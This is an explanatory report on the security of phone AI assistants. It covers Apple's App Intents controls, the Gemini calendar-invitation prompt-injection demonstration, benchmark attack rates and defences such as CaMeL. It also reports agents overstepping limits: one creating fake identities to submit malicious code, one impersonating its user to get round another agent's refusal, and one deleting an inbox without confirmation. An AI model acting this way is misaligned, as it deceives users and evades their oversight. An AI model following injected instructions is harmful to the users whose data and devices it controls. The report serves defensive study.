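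### How an app declares an intent

The developer writes the intent into the app's code, with a title, a description, typed inputs and the instructions that do the work. A messaging app might declare "Send Message", for example, with a contact and some text as its inputs. The user can then reach the action in different ways:

- In Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations, the user picks the action and arranges it in a sequence with others.
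- In Spotlight, the iPhone's search, the user looks the action up and runs it.
- With Siri, the user asks in ordinary language, and an AI model chooses the intent and fills in its inputs.

Prompt injection is mainly a danger with Siri, because in the other two cases the user has chosen the action.

Siri works best with intents that follow a schema, a template that Apple has defined for a common action. Apple's *Secure your app*, a session from its June 2026 developer conference, explains this with a fictional social network called Loose Leaf. Because Loose Leaf's "delete photo" intent follows Apple's schema for deleting photos, Siri's model can use it as a tool. If the user asks Siri to delete a blurry picture, the model selects the intent and the photo. The system decides whether the user must unlock the phone or confirm the deletion, and then Loose Leaf's own code deletes the photo.

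A schema gives the model a standard definition of the action, which leaves less room for misleading descriptions like those in the NSA's WhatsApp example. But the app's code may still not do what the schema defines.

Apps can also give Siri content to read. According to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*, developers can add their app's content to Spotlight's index, and Siri can then find it and show which app it came from.

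### Whether another company's agent can call an intent

Under iOS 27, outside agents almost certainly can't call other apps' intents themselves, such as the ChatGPT app calling a calendar's "create event" intent. Apple doesn't seem to state this outright, but its objections to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imply it. The DMA requires the largest platforms to give competitors the same access to their operating systems as their own services have. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple objects that it would have to give any virtual assistant "the ability to directly control other installed applications". It would have no reason to object if assistants could already do this.

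Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* notes that Apple linked ChatGPT to Siri in 2024 and didn't announce a rumoured extension to other chatbots at its 2026 conference. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, reported from the beta that users of the new Siri app can switch to ChatGPT at any time. This gives them a second chatbot to answer questions, which is different from letting ChatGPT operate their apps.

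A user can also build a shortcut in Shortcuts that takes text from a chatbot and passes it to a second app. But the user fixes the steps in advance, so the chatbot doesn't choose which functions to call.

### A timer and a deleted photo

Developers can control whether an intent is easy to discover, whether it runs on a locked phone and whether the user has to confirm it. For example, Loose Leaf has one intent that starts a timer for brewing tea, which seems harmless, and another that deletes a photo, which may be irreversible.

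| Control | Start a timer | Delete a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer can list it in Shortcuts and Spotlight | The developer can leave it out of both |
| Authentication | Could reasonably run on a locked phone | Should require authentication |
| Confirmation | Usually unnecessary, but the system may ask if the context looks risky | The system is likely to ask |

Limiting discovery is the weakest of these controls. According to skills.cat, an independent reference for developers, the "isDiscoverable" setting determines whether an intent appears in Shortcuts and Spotlight. It's less clear whether it also hides the intent from Siri's model. If an action is too dangerous for any assistant to perform, it is safer not to declare an intent for it.

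Authentication matters because people can talk to Siri without unlocking the phone. This lets someone with wet hands set a timer, but it could also let a thief give Siri commands. Under Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy*, an intent can run at any time, require authentication, or require the person to unlock the specific device that runs it.

If a developer doesn't set an authentication policy for an intent, it can run on a locked phone, according to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*. Intents that follow a schema are safer, because Apple sets a default policy for each schema and developers can only make it stricter. Apple's example assumes that the schema for deleting photos requires authentication. If Loose Leaf's developer tried to allow deletion on a locked phone, the app wouldn't build, and the error message would include the minimum policy.

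Authentication does not protect against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation can take effect while the owner is using the unlocked phone.

### When Siri asks for confirmation

Confirmation is the main protection in that case. Apple assigns risk information to every schema, and treats deleting data, sending it out and changing shared content as riskier than most actions. Once Siri's model has chosen an intent, the system combines this information with the current state of the device. If the overall risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm the action. If the user declines, the app never receives the call.

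The check happens after the model has chosen an action and before the app performs it, so a misled model can't skip it. In a submission to the European Commission, Apple (2026) describes a case in which the only safeguard was an instruction to the model. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the whole inbox of a director at Meta. The director had told it to wait for confirmation, but the agent lost that instruction partway through the task.

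Even setting a timer can be dangerous, because Apple's timer schema includes an optional text label that the model writes. An attacker's message could make Siri create a timer whose label contains further instructions. When the user later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the label and the attack continues in a new conversation. Apple therefore doesn't fully exempt timers from confirmation.

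Apple says only that the system is "more likely" to ask about risky actions, so a developer can't rely on it to ask about every deletion. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on its developer forum, says developers can also configure these checks for certain situations.

A confirmation prompt can still fail to stop an attack when the user is expecting the prompt. Apple distinguishes attacks that change which action runs from attacks that change the action's inputs. A user who asks Siri to summarise an email and is then asked to confirm deleting photos will probably refuse. But a user who asks Siri to message their mother expects to confirm a message, so if an attacker has replaced the recipient, the user will notice only if the prompt shows the recipient and they read it.

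Apple calls prompt injection "an active research area" and advises developers to start with fixed rules, because their guarantees are easier to work out. It also suggests removing personal data from the model's input and putting markers around untrusted text so that the model treats it as untrusted. Apple warns that an attacker may be able to write text that cancels out the markers. The company says it used some of these measures in the new Siri but doesn't say which.

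### What Apple has released since the delays

Apple announced Siri actions across several apps in 2024 and planned to release them in 2025. It missed that date, and Tiny Core Studios reports that the features were also missing from iOS 26.4 in spring 2026.

They finally came as part of Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June. Siri AI can search messages, emails and photos and take actions across apps. One of Apple's examples is finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, which requires Siri to read text written by other people. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training Siri AI.

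Other companies' apps have joined more slowly. In July, Chawake found that a test version could draw data from a few of them (*Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps*, 2026). Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September and added more Siri AI tools in iOS 27.2 on 26 October, according to Washenko (*Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, 2026).

Apple opened Siri AI more widely to developers on 3 November, with a developer preview of iOS 27.3. Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that the preview added custom app actions and skills with several steps. AiSeek's *iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026), an automated news summary, adds that Siri can pass the result from one app to another. Developers can test these features now but can't submit apps that use them to the App Store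 until spring 2027. Until then, Siri AI is probably most useful to people who keep their messages and calendar in Apple's own apps.

Custom actions, which use intents without a schema, also weaken one of the protections. Over the summer, developers weren't sure that Siri AI would use these intents at all. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's forum, one developer called the documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory". Custom actions can run on a locked phone unless the developer prevents it. Apple's June session also ties its risk information to schemas, so it is unclear how the system will rate the risk of a custom action. A developer who adds "cancel my subscription" to Siri should set the controls for locked-phone use and risk by hand.

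### Apple's case for a single caller

Because only the system calls an app's actions, Apple can keep out hostile apps without an allowlist of agents, and an app never has to work out which company's assistant is making a request. Apple can also fix a weakness in its confirmation rules for every app at once.

In its submission on draft EU rules for Android, Apple bases its argument on keeping apps isolated from one another. If any app is allowed to control the others, an attacker who compromises one can reach them all. Apple cites SharkBot, malware that used Android's accessibility features to read other apps, intercept login codes and start bank transfers.

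Apple also doubts that users can manage this risk by giving consent. It cites a survey of 205 people who granted permissions to AI agents, in which 90% allowed more access than necessary. When an agent wrongly declared that it needed certain data, 78.2% accepted this and shared it. These figures support Apple's objection to broad, lasting permissions. They also cast doubt on Apple's own confirmations, which depend on people reading what they approve, though a question about deleting one photo is easier to answer than one about access to every app.

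The argument from prompt injection is weaker, because it applies to Siri too. Apple's own submission says no language model is immune. Siri reads the same messages and invitations as a rival would, and it has access to far more apps than most rivals. As with Android's allowlist, blocking malicious assistants doesn't protect legitimate ones from prompt injection.

### The critics' reply

The European Commission enforces the DMA and had already ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other makers' watches and headphones. It rejects Apple's account. Its *EU Citizens Q&A* says the law doesn't forbid Siri AI and requires only that Apple give others equivalent access if the user consents. The law also allows security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. This is a narrower duty than the one Apple claims, to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access".

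The Commission's main concern is competition. It says it isn't for Apple "to choose which AI tools EU citizens get to use". A working paper from Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes assistants as becoming the main way people use their phones. If only Siri can book the restaurant and tell Ana, a rival with a better model may still lose its users.

Critics can also point to the Mac, where Apple launched Siri AI in the EU even though macOS places fewer restrictions on apps. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a commentary on the dispute, says this makes Apple's security case "ring a little hollow". Apple treats the devices differently because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA but not macOS. That legal difference doesn't show that outside assistants are safe on a Mac and dangerous on an iPhone.

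### An intermediary for outside assistants

Apple's proposed compromise is a Trusted System Agent, which would stand between outside assistants and the user's apps. For instance, a rival assistant would ask it to reply to Ana. Apple's agent would decide what data the rival needs, check the proposed action, ask the user to confirm if necessary, and carry it out. The rival wouldn't be able to read the user's other conversations.

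Apple could run its authentication and confirmation checks on outside callers without such an agent, because the checks happen outside Siri's model. But the risk evaluation also depends on the current context, which seems to include whether Siri has been reading untrusted text. Apple can't see what an outside assistant has read on its own company's servers. It could assume that the assistant has read untrusted text and ask for confirmation more often, but this would make rival assistants more tedious to use than Siri.

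An intermediary has disadvantages for competitors. A rival could understand a request perfectly and still fail because Apple's agent misunderstood it. In its submission, Apple complains that independent vetting of apps would remove "the referee from the pitch", but Apple would be deciding which requests were too dangerous while competing with the companies that make them.

Apple and the Commission disagree most sharply about timing. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission called this a request for an exemption from the law and said it could entrench Apple's position in a new market. Apple could have avoided that objection by holding Siri AI back until rivals had equivalent access.

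trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026) reported in December that Siri AI was still available in the EU only on Macs, so iPhone owners there could not use it. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said the company was working on a way to offer it to everyone while protecting privacy and security, and described its talks with the European Commission as constructive.

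## Misuse through a trusted assistant: the Gemini calendar-invitation demonstration

Apple's worry that an attacker might take control of an outside assistant applies equally to a platform maker's own assistant. In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that text in calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini misuse tools and apps it was authorised to use.

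This was a prompt injection. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send them an invitation, an email or a shared document. The victim then has to ask Gemini an ordinary question, such as what is on their calendar this week. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password, a malicious app on the phone or any training in AI research. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

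Calendar settings affect whether the attack gets that far. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. The stricter settings would stop many strangers, but Google warns that the "known senders" option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. That option also doesn't stop a jealous spouse or an intrusive boss, whom the researchers list among the likely attackers.

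### What the researchers made Gemini do

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant.

| Where the effect appeared | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|
| In the conversation | Gemini read out abuse, or promoted an investment |
| In the calendar | Gemini deleted an event, or added one |
| On the phone | Gemini opened a website that revealed the user's approximate location and started a download |
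| On the phone | Gemini sent out the titles of six meetings, or the subject line of an email |
| On the phone | Gemini opened Zoom and streamed video of the user |
| In the home | Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights |

The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android, because they relied on the operating system letting Gemini start those apps.

The researchers count 14 scenarios but demonstrated only 11. For phishing, they argued that Gemini could show a link to a fake login page as easily as it showed the investment link. For disinformation, they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, which planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory. They also described a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts, but did not build it.

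Some of the most alarming harms are also predictions of what could follow an attack. For example, the researchers opened a window in an apartment, but a burglar entering through it is hypothetical.

### Why the authorisation checks did not help

Gemini passed every check that stood between the invitation and these actions:

| Check | Why Gemini passed |
|---|---|
| Is this the real assistant? | It was Google's own software, running in the user's account |
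| May it use the calendar, email and home devices? | The user had connected them to Gemini |
| May it open other apps? | Android allowed it to |
| May Zoom use the camera? | Zoom already had that permission |
| Did the right part of Gemini start the action? | Gemini's central planner started it, as Google's rules required |

The last check was Google's attempt to contain this sort of problem. Gemini has a central planner and several specialised components, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only the planner can start a component, and the components don't share their working text, so the calendar component couldn't open a window directly.

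But the calendar component's answer to the planner has to include the titles of the user's events. The attacker's text reached the planner through this permitted route, and the planner had authority over everything else. If Google had blocked the route completely, Gemini couldn't have told users what was in their calendars.

This makes Gemini a confused deputy. The checks established that Gemini was allowed to open the window, but not whether it was the user or the sender of an invitation who wanted it open.

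The study used the tools Gemini had in early 2025, so it didn't test Android's AppFunctions. But it supports the Model Context Protocol blog's warning that a function's risk depends on what else the agent can reach. For example, an assistant that can read the calendar and open web pages could send the calendar's contents to a stranger.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use to assess cyberattacks on vehicles. It combines a score for impact with a score for likelihood.

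For impact, they rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage of each attack from negligible to critical, then used the worst of the four ratings. For likelihood, they gave each attack up to three points on each of six factors and took the average. Most of the attacks scored as follows:

| Factor | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | A computing graduate could do it |
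| Opportunity | 3 | The attacker can try at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation | 3 | Less than a day |
| User's involvement | 2 | The victim only has to do something routine |

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A grid then combines the likelihood and impact scores into a risk level. Opening the windows, for example, had a critical impact on privacy and was very likely, so its risk was critical.

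The paper rates 10 of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse and gives this as 73%, although 10 out of 14 is 71%. The researchers may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since they carried it out by both invitation and email. That would make it 11 out of 15, which is 73%.

This result doesn't depend much on the exact likelihood score. If every attack lost a point on one factor, most would drop from "very likely" to "likely", but the same ten would still be high risk or worse. The impact ratings are easier to dispute. Turning on someone's lights counts as high risk, the same level as finding out where they are. Stealing emails counts as critical, but the researchers extracted only a subject line.

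The label "very likely" is also misleading, because the score measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts one. Google said that it had not seen such attacks in the wild, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Attacks may have gone unnoticed, but the study gives no reason to think that many Gemini users had been victims.

The researchers also estimated the risk if Google adopted a set of defences they proposed. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. This lowered the average to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". No scenario was then rated above medium risk.

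That is a prediction, because the researchers didn't repeat their attacks against the defences. It is also fragile, since one more point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return six scenarios to high risk, including the theft of emails and the Zoom video.

### Google's fixes and a later finding

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In June, it supplied a statement for the paper saying it had added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers, which are models trained to recognise injected instructions. Google said it had tested these measures extensively and released them to all users before the researchers published.

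The statement thanks the researchers but calls their techniques "theoretical", a strange description of attacks they had filmed and shared with Google.

Google's fixes probably made those attacks harder, but they did not stop all attacks through calendar invitations. In January 2026, Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* reported that other instructions hidden in an invitation could make Gemini summarise a user's private meetings and copy the summary into a new calendar event. Google responded with further protections.

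### Prompt-injection rates in late 2026

The calendar study shows that the attacks could work on a phone, but not how often they would succeed. AI companies and security firms have since measured success rates, mainly on computers.

Much of this work comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. It ran a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Gray Swan reports that participants made more than 272,000 attempts and that no model was immune. Concealment matters because live views and activity logs protect users only if they can see that something looks wrong.

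Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from this benchmark and from its own tests in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI reported a figure for its GPT-6 Sol model on 7 October.

| Model | Test | How often attacks succeeded |
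|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark: 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer's screen, with 1,804 selected attacks | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | The same benchmark | 9.2% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Operating a computer's screen: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Using a web browser: 110 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios; none with full safeguards |
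| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each by a strong automated attacker | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios; 12.80% with extra safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside content | 2.87% |

Fable 5.1's results range from almost zero to more than half, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. OpenAI's figure can be ranked against the others only if the attacks, tasks and number of attempts are comparable.

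Attack success rates depend heavily on the quality of the attacker. An older automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts against Opus 5, another Claude model. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for the same 40 scenarios, and the rate rose to 90.93%. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well. Even so, the lower rate was mostly due to the weaker attacker.

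Fable 5.1's poor coding result was caused by a safeguard against misuse, which made the model's users easier to attack. Anthropic has a filter that detects requests related to cyberattacks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only against Opus 4.8 and failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The results for operating a screen are probably the most relevant to phones. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a screen and 0.0% when it called tools. This is some evidence that agents are safer calling functions that apps expose than automating the screen, though it comes from one model working on a computer.

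Screen operation has also improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and that the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Against Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in only two of 14 scenarios (14%). The gap is large, although the attackers in the two tests may have differed.

The comparison between companies is less certain. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but the results for competitors appear in Anthropic's own report. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against most competing models in 24% to 53% of cases. Gray Swan tested Claude without its protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the public versions of other companies' models, with any protections they included. If anything, this difference should have put Claude at a disadvantage.

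Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and its system card has a separate section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). PromptArmor advertises *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and the company sells protection against such attacks. The benchmark's tasks come from office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

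OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be completely solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also shows that benchmark results can quickly become outdated. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. After Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

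None of Anthropic's tests used a phone. The calendar study did, and it was independent of Google, but it reports only which attacks worked, without a success rate. Phone assistants also have different safeguards from coding agents and different powers, including access to the camera and the user's location. A success rate measured on a computer is therefore only a rough guide to what would happen on a phone.

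### Why a small rate can still matter

Suppose an attacker sends one malicious invitation to 10,000 people, and each person's assistant reads it once. If the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, which was the single-attempt success rate against Fable 5.1, the expected number of victims is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

This assumes that every assistant is as resistant as Fable 5.1, that the attack is as good as those Gray Swan selected, and that nobody blocks the invitation after the first complaints. An attacker would do worse with a clumsier attack and better against a weaker assistant. Sending more invitations costs almost nothing, which Nassi and colleagues list as one of the attack's main features.

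The ten victims are an average, and the actual number could be very different. All 10,000 people receive the same text, and many may use the same model, so the attack might usually fail against everyone but occasionally succeed against hundreds at once.

An attacker can also target the same person repeatedly. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and 15 attempts, this is about 1.5%, compared with the 1.0% that Gray Swan measured.

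The formula overstates the danger more as the attempts increase. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that show this clearly:

| Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts are mostly made in situations that resist every attack. Even so, a model that stopped 95% of single attempts failed in most cases when the attacker could make 100 attempts. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make the attacker more likely to be noticed, but a user who never opens old invitations may not notice them.

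### Tools with false descriptions

A malicious tool can mislead an agent without any message from a stranger. In the clearest documented case, a demonstration described by the NSA, a malicious MCP server's tool descriptions led an agent to expose a user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers attacked a setup they had built and used MCP servers rather than the functions that phone apps expose.

The low prompt-injection rates may not apply to false tool descriptions, because the tests mainly measure whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it is working on, such as an email. An agent reads a tool's description earlier, when it is deciding which tool to use, and has to rely on it to some extent. Anthropic's extra safeguards include a check on the results that tools return, but a false description can cause harm before any tool has returned a result.

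### Unwanted actions with no attacker

Agents can also cause harm when nobody has misled them. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged this behaviour severe.

A less serious case is closer to the problem of authorising agents. While monitoring its own staff's use of its models, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had asked a second agent to post a code review. The second agent refused because a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's consent. Without getting that consent, Fable 5.1 started a new agent, introduced itself by the user's name and repeated the instruction.

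Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. But the case shows that even an honest company's agent can misreport what its user wants, so the reasons callers supply for Android's access history can be false even without an attacker.

Training can accidentally encourage such behaviour. Some exercises that Anthropic used to teach its models to operate computers rewarded them for guessing login details, and the models began guessing them in other exercises too. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training. This habit would be especially worrying in screen automation, where an agent may reach a banking app's login page partway through a task.

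Newer models aren't consistently better in this respect. Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, ignores explicit limits less often than Anthropic's earlier models, but it is slightly more likely than Opus 5 to act without required human approval.

These cases all come from computers and servers, as does OpenClaw's deletion of a Meta director's inbox. Fable 5.1 could pose as the user because the new agent had only text to identify the user by. Phones have one advantage, at least for decisions that Android itself puts to the user, because Android's Computer Control keeps agents away from the screens where users grant permissions.

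## Proposals for checking each action an agent takes

In the calendar-invitation demonstration, Gemini had permission to open the windows, so a stricter check on its identity would not have stopped it. A useful check would have determined whether the instruction to open them came from the user or from the invitation.

Used alone, filters that look for malicious text have failed when attackers adapted to them, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls such pattern recognition fragile. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). CaMeL instead assumes that a model reading a stranger's text may be fooled, and limits what can happen next.

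### How CaMeL handles a request

In the researchers' own example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model reads the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
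2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the notes.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a piece of code that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

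Simon Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the split alone leaves a gap. Someone who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the wrong person.

The tags and policies are meant to close this gap. A policy might allow the email to go to an address the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other. Unlike Hardy's compiler, CaMeL's interpreter at least has a record that the address came from the notes and not from the user.

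The design may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's device. The company that hosts the larger model would then see the request but not the notes.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads can't add new actions to the program, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this property as requiring the agent's tool calls to follow a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the program takes.

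The trusted information includes tool descriptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a developer who describes a tool falsely, as in the NSA's WhatsApp example. It also doesn't help if the privileged model misunderstands the user and plans the wrong thing.

Protecting the data depends on the policies and on accurate tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tagging. For example, CaMeL tags a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. Someone who sees that the variable hasn't changed can still learn something about the secret. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, so Garby and colleagues built an alternative and checked its security theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

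Even perfect tracking can't separate legitimate actions from attacks when the user tells the agent to obey a document. One test asks the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructs. If an attacker has replaced the file, the agent makes the attacker's payment by doing what the user asked. The agent that Garby and colleagues built resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures were of this kind. CaMeL failed in the same way, and its creators placed such attacks outside the threats they set out to stop.

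### Lost tasks, policies and prompts

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on it using GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the published ones, but didn't specify which version of the CaMeL paper those results came from.

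| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL scores almost 30 points lower than the undefended agent when nobody is attacking, which is most of the time. It has the advantage under attack, when the undefended agent completes fewer tasks and also follows the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases.

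CaMeL's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same rate from a simple filter that completed 74.1% of tasks, and concluded that AgentDojo's attacks were too weak. The better argument for CaMeL is that its design doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

Other researchers have since run CaMeL. *SecureClaw*, which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version on all of AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues ran it on only the banking tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way.

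| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), all AgentDojo tasks | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw's own defence |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 37.5% | About twice as many with CaMeL's policies off |
| Li and colleagues, open-ended tasks with GPT-4o | 0% | 53.3% with no defence |

CaMeL stopped every attack in all three tests. With its policies off, most, but not all, attacks on the banking tasks still failed. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed an action that the task's fixed plan would never include, so the plan alone was generally enough to stop it. The policies, which halve the number of completed tasks, matter mainly for the other 47 pairings.

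The zero in the last row arises because CaMeL writes its program before it sees the page. If a shop's checkout page shows "please log in first", a useful agent logs in, but CaMeL can't add that step. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so AgentDojo barely tests for the problem. Every task in their own benchmark needs it. They also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, whereas a real user could have stepped in. Everyday requests probably need replanning more often than AgentDojo's tasks but less often than theirs.

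Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this among its limitations, and Willison, who has been involved in application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such rules. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes having AI models draft the rules for each application in advance, in a form that developers can read and correct.

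Policies don't remove prompts either, because every recipient the policy doesn't recognise may lead to another question for the user.

### Successors from 2026

Some newer designs let the agent keep adjusting its plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes Tacit, in which a single agent writes code, looks at the result and writes more. A compiler checks each piece of code before it runs and rejects code that could send protected data to the wrong place. According to Garby and colleagues, Tacit stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but its safety depends entirely on the compiler's checks, because the agent that writes the code also reads untrusted text.

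Progent, another defence, checks each action against rules about tools and their inputs. *Agent libOS* (2026) explains that Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. On the open-ended tasks on which CaMeL failed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25% with Progent and 52% with no defence.

CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's fixed plan and examines it earlier. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step, after the agent has already changed things. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert the program into a map of every path it could take and check the map before any tool runs. One of their rules for payments is:

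AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means that the rule holds at every point on every path. In words, the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model, which can try to write a better program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject safe plans.

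A different problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted, and the second agent treats the first as its user. The first agent can therefore receive an attacker's text as data and pass it to the second as part of a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of the whole group if any tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the second agent's planning model never receives the data.

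Their tests also give the best evidence on how CaMeL's effect on task success changes as models improve. On a set of professional tasks divided among several agents, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points, and Multi-CaMeL increased that loss by less than one point. But the researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures leave out the policies' effect, which probably accounted for more of the loss in the banking tests.

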